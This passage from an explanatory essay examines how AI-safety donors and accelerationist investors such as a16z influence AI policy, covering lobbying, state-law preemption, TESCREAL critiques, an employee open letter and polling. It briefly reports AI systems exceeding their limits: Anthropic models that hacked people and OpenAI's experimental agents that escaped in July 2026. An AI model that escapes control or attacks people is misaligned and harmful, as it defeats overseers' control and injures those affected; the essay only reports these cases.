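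METR also challenged Anthropic's next report. In August Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly but had not yet doubled its pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR's review of that report, dated 5 November in METR's *Updates*, said Anthropic had understated how fast its AI progress was speeding up. The review came two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, but it is weaker evidence than the May review because an investor could take faster progress as good news. In a separate assessment in November, METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because it could help other developers, so although METR could publish an unwelcome conclusion, readers couldn't check most of what supported it.

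Encode is a clearer case. In October 2026, a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress leaked. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, objected that it would override significant parts of state law and make it extremely hard for the federal government to block a dangerous system. He also criticised Anthropic for weakening its own safety policy, and for telling Congress that cases in which its models had hacked people were best understood as misconfiguration, a statement it later withdrew. Amodei replied publicly and at length. Tallinn's fund has supported Encode, so one of Anthropic's larger individual shareholders has helped fund an organisation that opposes what the company wants from Congress.

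Transformer has also criticised people on its funder's side. Its article on Public First's secret donors embarrassed a network that wants stricter AI rules, and its *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* called Amodei's approach to building AI negligently risky. Coefficient remained Transformer's main funder after both articles.

These examples are good evidence against the cruder version of the charge, that donors use grantees to protect their shares. No critic has cited a case in which Coefficient or Tallinn stopped funding a group for harming Anthropic. Holly Elmore's complaint comes closest, but it concerns money that Coefficient never gave to PauseAI US.

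But a safety donor may want to fund criticism of Anthropic. Tallinn invested in the company and still doubted that anyone should be building systems like its own. A harsh report from METR could cost him money as a shareholder but please him as a philanthropist. Stronger evidence of independence would be a grantee that studied AI for several years, publicly concluded that the risk of extinction was negligible, and still had its grant renewed. Levine told Politico that many of Open Philanthropy's AI policy grantees don't particularly share its concerns about catastrophe. If so, a list of those grantees and the size of their grants would be a better defence than another critical review of Anthropic.

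### The questions that donors choose

Donors can shape a field without changing anybody's mind. Suppose 100 researchers are interested in AI policy. Twenty of them worry most about extinction, and 80 worry most about other things. A donor pays for 20 full-time posts and gives 15 to the first group and five to the second. Three quarters of the full-time researchers now worry most about extinction, compared with a fifth of the original 100. All 20 can truthfully say that nobody told them what to think. But a senator who asks them for advice will hear a majority view that results from the donor's choice of whom to fund.

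Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues described a process like this in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They argued that people interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and existential risk had merged into one community, whose ways of recruiting members and producing knowledge reinforce each other. They studied online forums, career advice, AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. A student might discover the subject on a forum, get career advice from another user, win an essay prize and then join a research group. Later students then read that student's work. As members move into companies, universities and policy organisations, they take the community's assumptions with them.

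This account explains how a few donors could have a large effect, but it doesn't show that the community is wrong. Cancer researchers also train their successors, and large funders decide which cancers get attention. The important question is whether outsiders can test the community's claims. They can test a claim about how well a model writes code more easily than a forecast that machines will escape human control, and forecasts of that kind depend most on shared assumptions.

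In its *Conflict of Interest Policy*, Coefficient Giving acknowledges that many of its team members have close personal ties to organisations that benefit from its grants. These ties help staff judge people, but they also give an advantage to applicants the staff already know. A conflict policy can keep a grantmaker out of a decision about a spouse's employer, but it can't do much when people across the profession know each other from the same few conferences.

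The choice of research questions may also favour Anthropic. A commenter in *Politico article on Open Phil, Horizon Fellowship and EA*, an EA Forum discussion, cites Elmore's view that many EA institutions avoid funding public campaigns for a pause because they want to keep their influence with AI companies. If she is right, researchers would have plenty of money to study how Anthropic could build AI more safely and much less to study whether it should stop. Moskovitz's small gift to PauseAI Global shows that there are exceptions.

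METR's newer donors reduce its dependence on any one patron, but its staff still come largely from the community that the older donors built. Government money could draw on a wider group of people, but it would also let officials decide which evaluators to hire and which dangers to study. In 2025 the White House's AI adviser thought the leading safety company was scaring people to win favourable rules.

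## The charge that accelerationism serves its investors

When David Sacks accused Anthropic of frightening people to win favourable rules, he was advising the president on AI, and he and his venture firm held stakes in hundreds of technology companies. Critics make a similar charge against accelerationist investors, saying that e/acc gives rich people a moral reason to do what already makes them money. If faster technology saves lives and delay leads to deaths, an investor who lobbies against AI rules is helping humanity, and his financial gain is incidental. In Yandle's terms, he is both the Baptist, who supports a policy on moral grounds, and the bootlegger, who profits from it.

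A safety donor profits from a law only if researchers, legislators and markets all respond in the right way. Accelerationist investors own the shares, hire the lobbyists and collect the gains themselves, so hardly anyone disputes their financial interest. People disagree about whether the rules these investors oppose would do more good than harm. Carpenter and Moss count industry influence as capture only if it pushes policy away from the public interest, so someone who expects most AI laws to do harm will deny that the investors' lobbying qualifies. It is also unclear how much the philosophy contributes to this opposition, since industries fought regulation long before accelerationism.

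### a16z's federal lobbying

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) must report its spending on federal lobbying. Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025) gives the totals for 2023 and 2024. The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group that campaigns against corporate influence, puts the total for 2023 through 2025 at $6.24 million. Subtracting the Axios figures leaves about $3.6 million for 2025.

| Period | Federal lobbying, $ million |
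|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.95 |
| 2024 | 1.7 |
| 2025 | about 3.6 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 0.66 |

These are small sums for Washington lobbying. Meta spent $26.29 million in 2025, about seven times as much, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI Action, complained that all the money was on the side of no regulation at all. But he was responding to spending by three companies, including Anthropic, which reported $2.11 million for the third quarter, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

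a16z's influence seems to come from access more than from its lobbying budget. Its chief lobbyist, Collin McCune, had become the first outsider whom senior White House and Republican congressional aides regularly called about AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026). A former White House official went further and told Bloomberg that McCune could veto any proposal on AI. These accounts come from unnamed people, and "veto" may be an exaggeration. The firm's election giving, $115.5 million according to Engadget's *Andreessen Horowitz is the midterm elections' biggest donor*, was more than 18 times its federal lobbying over the previous three years, which may help to explain why officials take its calls.

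### SB 1047 and later state laws

The firm's first big fight over AI was against SB 1047, a 2024 California bill by state senator Scott Wiener that covered models costing more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers of these models to follow a written safety plan and be able to shut a model down. It would also have let the state sue them if a model caused mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage. The Revolving Door Project found that a16z paid the lobbying firm Axiom Advisors $129,750 in 2023 and 2024 to oppose the bill.

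Few start-ups spend $100 million on training a model, so the bill would rarely have applied directly to the small companies a16z defends. The better argument against it was that it could hurt them indirectly, because many start-ups build their products on free models released by larger companies such as Meta. If California could sue a developer over what other people did with its model, the developer might stop releasing models, and the start-ups would have to pay for an alternative.

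When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he gave a different reason, writing that a law limited to the largest models could give the public a false sense of security because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. A bill that met his objection would have covered more start-ups, which a16z would presumably have liked even less. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed SB 1047, so the veto is weak evidence of what a16z's $129,750 achieved.

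A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law that makes developers of the most advanced models publish safety reports, although a16z had lobbied against it. He did veto AB 1064, a child safety bill that the firm opposed. In New York, a16z, OpenAI and other companies got the legislature's RAISE Act narrowed significantly before Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025. By then a16z was mostly getting state safety bills weakened rather than defeated.

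### The attempts to override state laws

Lobbying state by state is slow. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to a count by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, cited in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Much of the industry therefore wants preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws.

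On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI laws from President Trump's budget bill. Supporters then tried to add federal preemption of those laws to the annual defence bill and failed again, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. A month earlier, Andreessen had written on X that "a 50-state patchwork is a startup killer". According to the Revolving Door Project, Bloomberg reported that a16z influenced the order's contents.

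But a president can't repeal state laws, and the law firm O'Melveny noted in *White House Executive Order Aims to Set National AI Policy* (2025) that the order did not immediately override any. The National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* reported that in May 2026 the Commerce Department's review of state laws was still stalled, as were the steps the order required from two other agencies.

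Colorado shows how federal pressure might work anyway. Elon Musk's xAI, in which a16z has invested, and the Justice Department sued over the state's 2024 AI Act. Before any court ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that dropped many of the act's safety and testing requirements, according to the privacy group EPIC, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). But by December 2025 Polis had already convened a working group to soften the law, so the lawsuits may only have sped up the change.

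a16z published its own plan for federal legislation the week after Trump signed the order. It would bar children under 13 from using AI without a parent's permission and let states keep enforcing their criminal and civil laws against harmful uses, according to The Daily Upside's *Child Protection, National Security Lead Proposed AI Laws from Andreesen Horowitz*. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework that drew much the same line. It would let states enforce general laws on fraud and child protection but not regulate the development of AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). Horowitz had argued for much the same division in 2023.

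The first detailed bill to adopt this line came with conditions. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build models. In return, the largest developers would have had to pay for independent audits every six months, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The safety rules then moved to a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Horowitz had opposed regulating by the number of operations, so he would have to give up one of his principles to accept preemption in this form.

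The terms have since become worse for the industry. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and on 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which any state law stricter than the federal one would survive, so companies would still have to follow the strictest states' laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes. At the beginning of December 2026, no federal statute generally overrode state AI laws.

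### Investors in government

Safety donors paid for fellows who advised senators. On the accelerationist side, some of the investors took government posts themselves.

| Person | Firm | Government post | Dates | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Sacks | Craft Ventures, co-founder | White House AI and crypto adviser | Named December 2024, left March 2026 | Co-chairs the president's science and technology council |
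| Sriram Krishnan | a16z, former general partner | Senior White House adviser on AI | Named December 2024, left June 2026 | Starting an AI policy institution |
| Scott Kupor | a16z, former managing partner | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Took office July 2025 | In post in mid-2026 |
| Marc Andreessen | a16z, co-founder | Member of the science and technology council | Named March 2026 | In post in mid-2026 |

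Kupor is the weakest example, because his agency manages the federal workforce and doesn't write AI rules. Krishnan is a stronger one. He helped shape Trump's AI action plan, according to *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* (Constantin, 2026), and Sacks said he would go on advising the White House from outside. Such moves also have an innocent explanation. A president who wants advice on AI needs people who understand it, and many of them have worked for or invested in AI companies.

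Sacks has faced the most serious accusations. Fortune's *It's good business to be the U.S. AI and crypto czar* (2025) describes a New York Times investigation of his finances, published at the end of November 2025. The Times reported that he had pushed to remove obstacles for AI companies, had made recommendations that ran counter to national security advice, and still held hundreds of technology investments, many of which his policies could help. His media company had also co-hosted an AI summit where Trump was the main speaker.

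According to Gizmodo's *438 Reasons to Doubt That David Sacks Should Work*, the Times found that 438 companies backed by Sacks or Craft were classed as software or hardware firms but presented themselves as AI companies. The official labels therefore greatly understated Sacks's financial interest in AI. But start-ups often call themselves AI companies to impress investors, so some of the 438 may have little to gain from AI policy.

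Sacks was a "special government employee", a part-time status that let him keep his job at Craft but limited him to 130 days of government work in any 12 months. In September 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren and other Democrats wrote to ask whether he had exceeded the limit. It counts only days worked, so a long stay in the post doesn't prove that he did. When he left in March 2026, he said he had reached the end of his time as a special employee, according to The Straits Times' *White House AI czar David Sacks to step down*.

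Sacks replied that the Times had spent months pursuing accusations it couldn't support, and his lawyers said it had ignored the government's ethics guidance, according to The Block's *White House AI and crypto czar David Sacks rejects fresh conflict* (2025). He and Craft sold more than $200 million of cryptocurrency holdings after his appointment, according to an official memo described in *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* (Weiss, 2025). He also sold stakes in Amazon, Meta and xAI, though he and Craft kept more than 400 AI-related investments, according to *Armies of lobbyists helped Big Tech rack up victories* by Issue One, an advocacy group that wants to reduce the influence of money in politics.

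Sacks could keep these holdings because the White House gave him ethics waivers. American criminal law normally forbids officials to work on matters that affect their own finances, but the government can waive the ban if it judges the financial interest too small to influence them. Kathleen Clark, a law professor who studies government ethics, told Michigan Public (2025) that his were "sham ethics waivers" that lacked the required objective analysis. A waiver makes it lawful to act despite a conflict of interest, but it doesn't remove the conflict. Because Sacks had several hundred holdings, it is hard to show that any one decision enriched him, but almost any rule that helped AI companies in general would have helped some of his.

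### The case for the investors

Licensing can favour large companies over newcomers, as Stigler's theory predicts, and so can inconsistent state laws. Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, gave the example of laws that require a website to check its users' ages but limit the personal information it may collect to do so. He argued that such conflicts burden small businesses most and could drive some services out of a state, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

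This argument is much stronger against some laws than others. Colorado's original act put duties on companies that merely used certain AI systems, so a small business could have faced costs. But the FRONTIER Act exempts anyone who doesn't train an enormous model. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, told the same panel that even a three-year freeze on state laws would be too long because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

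Start-ups also have few lobbyists of their own, and a venture firm can speak for hundreds of them at once. The American Innovators Network, the start-up coalition that a16z helped to launch, paid one lobbying firm $10,000 in the first quarter of 2026 to promote preemption. Still, the largest tech companies want preemption too, and Andreessen sits on the board of Meta, which spends more on federal lobbying than any other company. Because the interests of "Little Tech" and Big Tech overlap here, it is hard to tell whose a16z is defending.

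The investors also mostly admit what they want, which counts in their favour. a16z publishes a policy newsletter, and in *Catching Up on the Current Moment in AI Policy* its lobbyist McCune discusses what federal and state rules mean for Little Tech. Chris Dixon, a partner at the firm, has openly asked for rules on cryptocurrency, as Horowitz has. Dixon wrote in 2024 that many industries came to Washington to roll back rules but that "we have come to DC asking to establish them", according to Bloomberg's *VC Firm A16z Pledges $23 Million to Fairshake for 2026 Midterms* (2024). But a16z isn't open about everything. It quietly gave millions to a pro-cryptocurrency 501(c)(4) group, which doesn't have to name its donors, according to Puck's *Marc Andreessen Eats Washington*.

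E/acc's pseudonymous founders started it more than a year before Andreessen published his manifesto, so investors didn't invent it as a cover story. This is good evidence that the first believers were sincere. It doesn't show why investors took up the idea, since they could use it to justify their business interests without having invented it.

### Whether the investors control the movement

Verdon argued for capitalism and against delay from the start of e/acc, before the investors arrived. This was the part of its message most useful to them, which suggests that they did not capture the movement, since capture should have changed the message. Andreessen's manifesto kept Verdon's argument and listed his pseudonym among its "patron saints".

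The investors' politics did move away from the original idea. Nothing in Verdon's physics implies that the federal government should write AI rules instead of California, or that a 12-year-old should need a parent's permission to use a chatbot. a16z's programme is more moderate than e/acc and much easier to defend in a congressional hearing. But the firm wrote it in its own name and didn't rewrite anyone else's doctrine. e/acc has no official doctrine or membership, so there is very little for an investor to take over.

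It is also hard to tell whether e/acc writers feel free to oppose their rich allies. On the safety side, Encode attacked Anthropic's draft bill even though Jaan Tallinn's fund had supported Encode. There is no well-known equivalent among e/acc writers, but this is weak evidence that investors control them, because most have no grant or salary that an investor could take away. Verdon's chip company does need investors, but they want working chips and may not care what he writes.

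Groups that depend on the investors have disagreed in public. In 2026 Build American AI, part of the Leading the Future network, supported SB 315, an Illinois bill on advanced AI, while the American Innovators Network criticised it. a16z backs both. According to the Revolving Door Project, the journalist Ian Krietzberg suggested that the firm was trying "to hedge its bets". If so, a16z was directing both groups. But it may be that neither had to ask a16z before taking a position, and which explanation is right can't be determined from the public record.

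Richer allies have also split. OpenAI, in which a16z holds a stake, supported a federal order on testing advanced models that Sacks helped to kill in May 2026. It was also pushing for state-level AI regulation with the White House's blessing, according to Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order*. Any central direction of accelerationist investors evidently doesn't extend to OpenAI.

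### What the investors got

The fight over the testing order is the best evidence that accelerationist ideas have had an effect of their own. After Anthropic's Mythos model raised fears about hacking, the White House considered government checks on powerful models before release. Kevin Hassett, who ran the National Economic Council, compared the idea to the approval of new drugs. The order that reached Trump was milder and did not set up a formal licensing system, but Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg still persuaded the White House to drop it.

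Semafor's sources said the three succeeded because they could appeal to an "accelerationist crowd" among officials, including some of Hassett's own staff and people in the vice president's office. If so, shared belief gave the investors an advantage that money alone might not have given them. But much of Trump's own movement favoured regulating AI, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026).

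The table compares the investors' main aims with the outcomes.

| Aim | Who decided | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Defeat SB 1047 | California's governor | Vetoed in 2024 |
| End President Biden's AI order | President | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Ban state AI laws for ten years | Congress | Rejected in July 2025 |
| Defeat SB 53 | California's legislature and governor | Became law in September 2025 |
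| Put federal pressure on states | President | Order signed in December 2025 |
| Stop the federal testing order | President | Dropped in May 2026 |
| Override state laws by statute | Congress | Not passed by December 2026 |

The investors have done best when one person could give them what they wanted and worst when they needed a majority of legislators. A president's staff can act on a phone call from McCune, but senators have to defend their votes to voters. Executive orders are easy to undo, though, because a new president can cancel them as quickly as Trump cancelled Biden's.

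Some of these wins would probably have come without the investors. Trump's party had promised to revoke Biden's order before the 2024 election, and Newsom had plenty of other reasons to veto SB 1047. There is stronger evidence that the investors influenced the testing order, because the White House had prepared it and changed course after they objected. But even that win was incomplete. Infobae reported that on 29 September 2026 six leading companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, promised at the White House to accept outside audits and tighter internal controls. Trump called the pact morally binding, so it has no legal force, but the companies agreed to some of the scrutiny that Sacks and his allies had fought.

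### Gaps in the record

Reporters know much more about how safety donors spend their money than about how venture firms spend theirs. Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund publish their grants, so Politico could look up what Open Philanthropy gave RAND and then ask what RAND's staff were doing in Congress. Venture firms publish no similar list, and although their investments often become public, their fees, their payments to most consultants and their partners' conversations with officials usually don't.

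Lobbying reports fill only part of this gap. When Raab Government Strategies registered with the Clerk of the House of Representatives to lobby for a16z, it had to name its client and the subjects it would work on, but not what it would ask for. The $6.24 million a16z spent on lobbying also covered cryptocurrency and other subjects, and the reports don't show how much went to AI. This is why so much of what is known about McCune's influence comes from unnamed officials. Counting documented connections will therefore overstate the safety donors' influence relative to a16z's.

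Sacks and Andreessen now advise the president through a federal advisory committee, which normally has to open its meetings and papers to the public. That rule doesn't cover private phone calls to the White House, and Sacks had already left its staff when he helped stop the testing order.

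## Whether the two camps are one elite, and who else supports them

Some critics accept both charges of capture because they think the two camps belong to the same elite. These critics found a larger audience after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within a week. Much of the press described the dispute as a fight between effective altruists on the board and accelerationists outside it. The critics responded that neither side should decide the future of AI.

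### The TESCREAL argument

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who runs the research institute DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven connected beliefs or communities:

- transhumanism, which holds that people should use technology to remake the human body and mind
- extropianism, a free-market version of it
- singularitarianism, the expectation that superhuman AI will transform the world
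- cosmism, which looks forward to minds spreading through space
- rationalism
- effective altruism
- longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter enormously

Their argument has five main steps, according to the summary by Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*.

1. The seven have a common ancestry. Twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism, and the other beliefs are closely tied to it. Many people hold several of them at once.
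2. They share a picture of the future in which artificial general intelligence (AGI) brings either paradise or extinction.
3. Billionaires attracted to this picture have put tens of billions of dollars behind it and so encouraged the race to build AGI. Gebru and Torres name Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried, but also Andreessen, Elon Musk and the investor Peter Thiel.
4. Nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, because nobody can list what it should and shouldn't be used for. The race therefore produces unsafe products, and marginalised people suffer most from them.
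5. Warnings about extinction let AI companies pose as protectors of humanity and avoid blame for harm they already cause.

In Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, Torres places e/acc in the same family and calls the two camps' quarrel a "family dispute". Longtermists want to maximise value and Guillaume Verdon wants to maximise the use of energy, but both conclude that civilisation should grow, avoid stagnation and settle space. Verdon named his company Extropic, a word the extropians had made popular. On a map of ideologies five feet wide, Torres would put the two camps an inch apart, and both three feet from the researchers who study bias and exploitation in today's AI.

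Some people within the two camps also see them as closely related. Emmett Shear, who replaced Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive for a few days, described himself as a "doomer" who was basically e/acc about everything except human-level AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), now the best-known source of warnings about extinction from AI, began in 2000 with the stated mission of accelerating the development of AI.

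Good evidence supports the third step. Tallinn and Moskovitz feared AGI, yet their early investments helped start companies now racing to build it. The sum of tens of billions must include investments as well as gifts, since philanthropists gave AI safety only about $500 million in 2025. The ancestry matters less, because an idea with disreputable origins can still be correct. A forecast that AI will escape human control has to be judged on evidence about AI.

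### Harms that neither camp puts first

Molly White reaches a similar conclusion without drawing on the history of eugenics. She argues in Citation Needed that both philosophies can excuse almost anything a rich follower wants to do. Both also assume that superhuman AI is close, which draws attention away from underpaid data workers, biased algorithms and artists who have lost control of their work. White asks where to find the billionaires who adopted one of these philosophies and then decided their own wealth was indefensible.

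Moskovitz and Tuna come closest, since they plan to give away most of their wealth, though they keep a say in how it is used. White accepts that some effective altruists donate a great deal and live modestly.

The media scholar Ethan Zuckerman, writing in Prospect, grants that both camps are sincere but objects that people are bad at solving problems far from their own experience. He would rather ask whose knowledge goes into AI systems, since the text used to train them leans heavily towards American and British sources.

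In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) tried to measure what AI safety researchers leave out, using a language model to sort 69,290 papers accepted at ten leading conferences from 2020 to 2025. Safety papers grew from about 35 a year to about 1,300, or from 0.5 percent of the total to 6.4 percent, and overtook papers on AI ethics. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and 11 percent mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 percent of the ethics papers.

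Part of that gap follows from how the study defined its categories. Each paper could go into only one, and the study defined ethics as research on harms such as discrimination, so a paper mainly about racial bias would normally count as ethics however dangerous its author thought the bias was. The growth of safety research is a firmer finding, but it doesn't show who paid for the safety papers or that ethics researchers would have had more money without them.

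The line between present and future harm has also moved since White wrote. Since OpenAI's experimental agents escaped in July 2026, California's attorney general has served the company with an investigative subpoena, and the Federal Trade Commission has started investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Zvi Mowshowitz. Regulators are now treating a version of loss of control, which used to be the standard example of a speculative worry, as ordinary corporate negligence.

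### Shared premises, opposite policies

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a reply in a magazine with ties to effective altruism, Brennan accepts that the label has some use. Brennan says a medieval peasant would notice that Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections, free criticism of rulers and equal laws, and a visitor to Silicon Valley might notice how many assumptions Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marc Andreessen share. But nobody would infer that the two parties are one. Brennan also objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all, although many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman.

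Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts. Two people with the same values could fund opposite campaigns because they estimate the risk of extinction from AI differently. Suppose both care equally about a good future, and delaying AI by a year would lose 0.1 percent of its value. One puts the risk at 10 percent and thinks the extra year would cut it to 9. She expects about 90.9 percent of the full value with the delay (0.91 × 0.999) and 90 percent without it, so she wants to wait. The other puts the risk at zero. He expects 99.9 percent with the delay and 100 percent without it, so he wants to hurry.

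Some on the left also oppose the TESCREAL label. James Hughes, who runs a futurist institute, and the researcher Eli Sennesh criticised it on Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times* (2025). The title of their essay about it links the attack on TESCREAL to conspiracy theories.

The donors have spent more than $100 million fighting each other in elections, which shows that they want different laws. They could still belong to one elite, since members of an elite have often fought in earnest over how to run things. NDTV Profit carried a Bloomberg description of both networks as "unabashed promoters of AI largely backed by tech money". No network of comparable size represented voters who wanted less AI, or wanted someone outside the industry to control it.

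The critics are therefore right that the argument is narrow, but it still matters who wins. The outcome could affect whether companies face compulsory audits and whether Congress overrides state AI laws.

### Links in people and money

The donors and investors have known each other for years, and several of their fortunes are connected. Most of these links are old, and some are weaker than they appear.

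Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) was one of the first venture firms to invest in Asana, Moskovitz's software company, in 2009. But the money that now pays for AI safety came mainly from Facebook. Andreessen has been a director of Facebook, now Meta, since 2008, so if Moskovitz still holds shares, Andreessen helps oversee that investment.

In 2009 a16z joined a group of investors that bought most of Skype from eBay, which had acquired the company in 2005. Tallinn made his Skype money from the 2005 sale, so a16z's purchase did not make him rich.

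Thiel was an important early donor to MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, but later turned against its pessimism about AI. MIRI kept its views and found other patrons, including Tallinn. It is a small example of a safety group continuing after a donor changed his mind. FTX's collapse could not test this, because its donors stopped giving when they lost their money.

Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015 for research on AI safety. He founded xAI in 2023 and later helped to stop the federal testing order. Of all these people, he has most clearly paid for both sides. Despite his gift, the institute still campaigns for limits on companies like his.

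The two camps are also currently linked through a16z's stakes in Safe Superintelligence and OpenAI, companies that the safety side cares about too. Those stakes don't give a16z a say over Coefficient Giving or Tallinn's fund.

The same method would implicate the critics. The MacArthur Foundation and the Omidyar Network belong to a coalition that plans to spend $500 million on AI, with priorities that include labour and democracy, according to Broadband Breakfast. Pierre Omidyar founded eBay, which bought Skype from Tallinn and his colleagues and later sold most of it to a group that included a16z. Gebru's institute started with money from the MacArthur and Ford foundations, among others, and Ford later bought some of FTX's shares in Anthropic. That doesn't mean Gebru works for Anthropic. Rich people and large foundations invest in many of the same things, so a link between them matters only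 if someone can use it to reward or punish.

### The members of each movement

According to Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, about 1,850 people answered the 2024 survey of effective altruists. Rethink Priorities, which ran the survey, has received money from Coefficient. About 69 percent of respondents were men, 70 percent leaned left, and many had attended highly ranked universities. The survey doesn't seem to have asked about income. Answering was voluntary, so the 1,850 responses are not a count of members, but they suggest a movement of thousands or tens of thousands rather than millions.

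Such a group would look like an elite even if Moskovitz had no connection to it. But large donors don't pay all its members. More respondents than in the previous survey said they were earning to give, which means putting money into the movement instead of taking it out. The most engaged members were more likely to prefer direct work, which often means a job at an organisation that the large donors support. The people who do most to shape what the movement says are therefore probably the least independent of those donors.

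The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Building sustainable momentum* reports that participation in its programmes grew by 20 to 25 percent in a year, after falling in 2023 and 2024. The centre says it achieved this without spending more. If so, extra money doesn't explain the growth. But safety donors support the centre, and people who attend a subsidised programme may not keep the movement going if the subsidy ends.

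Nobody seems to have surveyed e/acc in the same way, and it has no membership to count. Supporters have held parties, including one at a San Francisco nightclub in November 2023. Verdon's social media following is a poor measure of support, because following an account takes no commitment and opponents do it too. The movement would easily survive losing its rich sympathisers, since it barely uses their money, but it is hard to say how many people would be left.

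### *Pacing the Frontier*

The open letter that AI company employees published on 28 July 2026 is better evidence of support outside the donors' circle, because the signers' salaries come from the companies they want governments to be able to slow down. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a GitHub user's copy of the list from that day, lists 1,134 signers.

| Employer | Signers | Share |
|---|---|---|
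| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Others | 18 | 2% |

The total soon rose to 1,324, according to Willison. Anthropic's 533 signers were about a tenth of the roughly 5,300 people it employed that September. Many signers worked at companies that a16z partly owns, among them OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and John Schulman of Thinking Machines Lab. Accelerationist investment in their companies did not lead these employees to share the investors' views.

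The signers asked for less than the headlines suggested. They wanted the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz stresses that they were asking for preparation for future coordination, not a change of pace now. An employee who hoped that nobody would ever use the tools could still sign.

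It was also not a revolt against management, since Fortune (2026) lists Dario Amodei among the signers and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A critic could see it as an attempt by the leading companies to agree on a speed that suits them all. But 267 people, almost a quarter of the launch list, signed anonymously, which suggests that some still expected trouble for speaking up.

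The safety donors also had a small part in the letter through their support for Encode, which helped to organise it. According to Encode's *Donate*, the group refuses money from AI companies and from executives at the leading ones, but has accepted gifts from their ordinary employees. Organisational help can explain the letter's timing and its good website, but it can't easily explain why more than a thousand well-paid people signed it.

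Two people on the launch list later resigned from their jobs, which takes more commitment than signing. They were Jacob Coxon at Anthropic and Robert O'Callahan, who was working on faster AI chips at Google and said that AI was already progressing too fast. Mowshowitz sees such departures as evidence against the theory that talk of extinction is marketing, because companies that wanted the publicity would not discourage their own staff from talking. That argument is less convincing now that Amodei has signed a letter himself.

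### Public opinion

Far more Americans agree with the safety camp than belong to it. In a national poll from autumn 2026 that Mowshowitz cites, nearly 8 in 10 favoured slowing or stopping AI development. David Shor, a Democratic pollster, found that 80 percent of voters thought AI was likely to cause widespread job losses within five to ten years, and 64 percent thought it likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Large majorities in both parties wanted immediate government action, even after Shor raised the risk from China, one of the accelerationists' main arguments. In the NBC exit poll in November, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

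These figures suggest that e/acc has little public support. If nearly 8 in 10 people want AI to slow down or stop, just over 2 in 10 are left, and they include people who prefer the present pace or have no opinion as well as those who want a faster one. But those who want AI to slow down or stop range from people who would ban advanced AI to people who would be content with a few months' testing.

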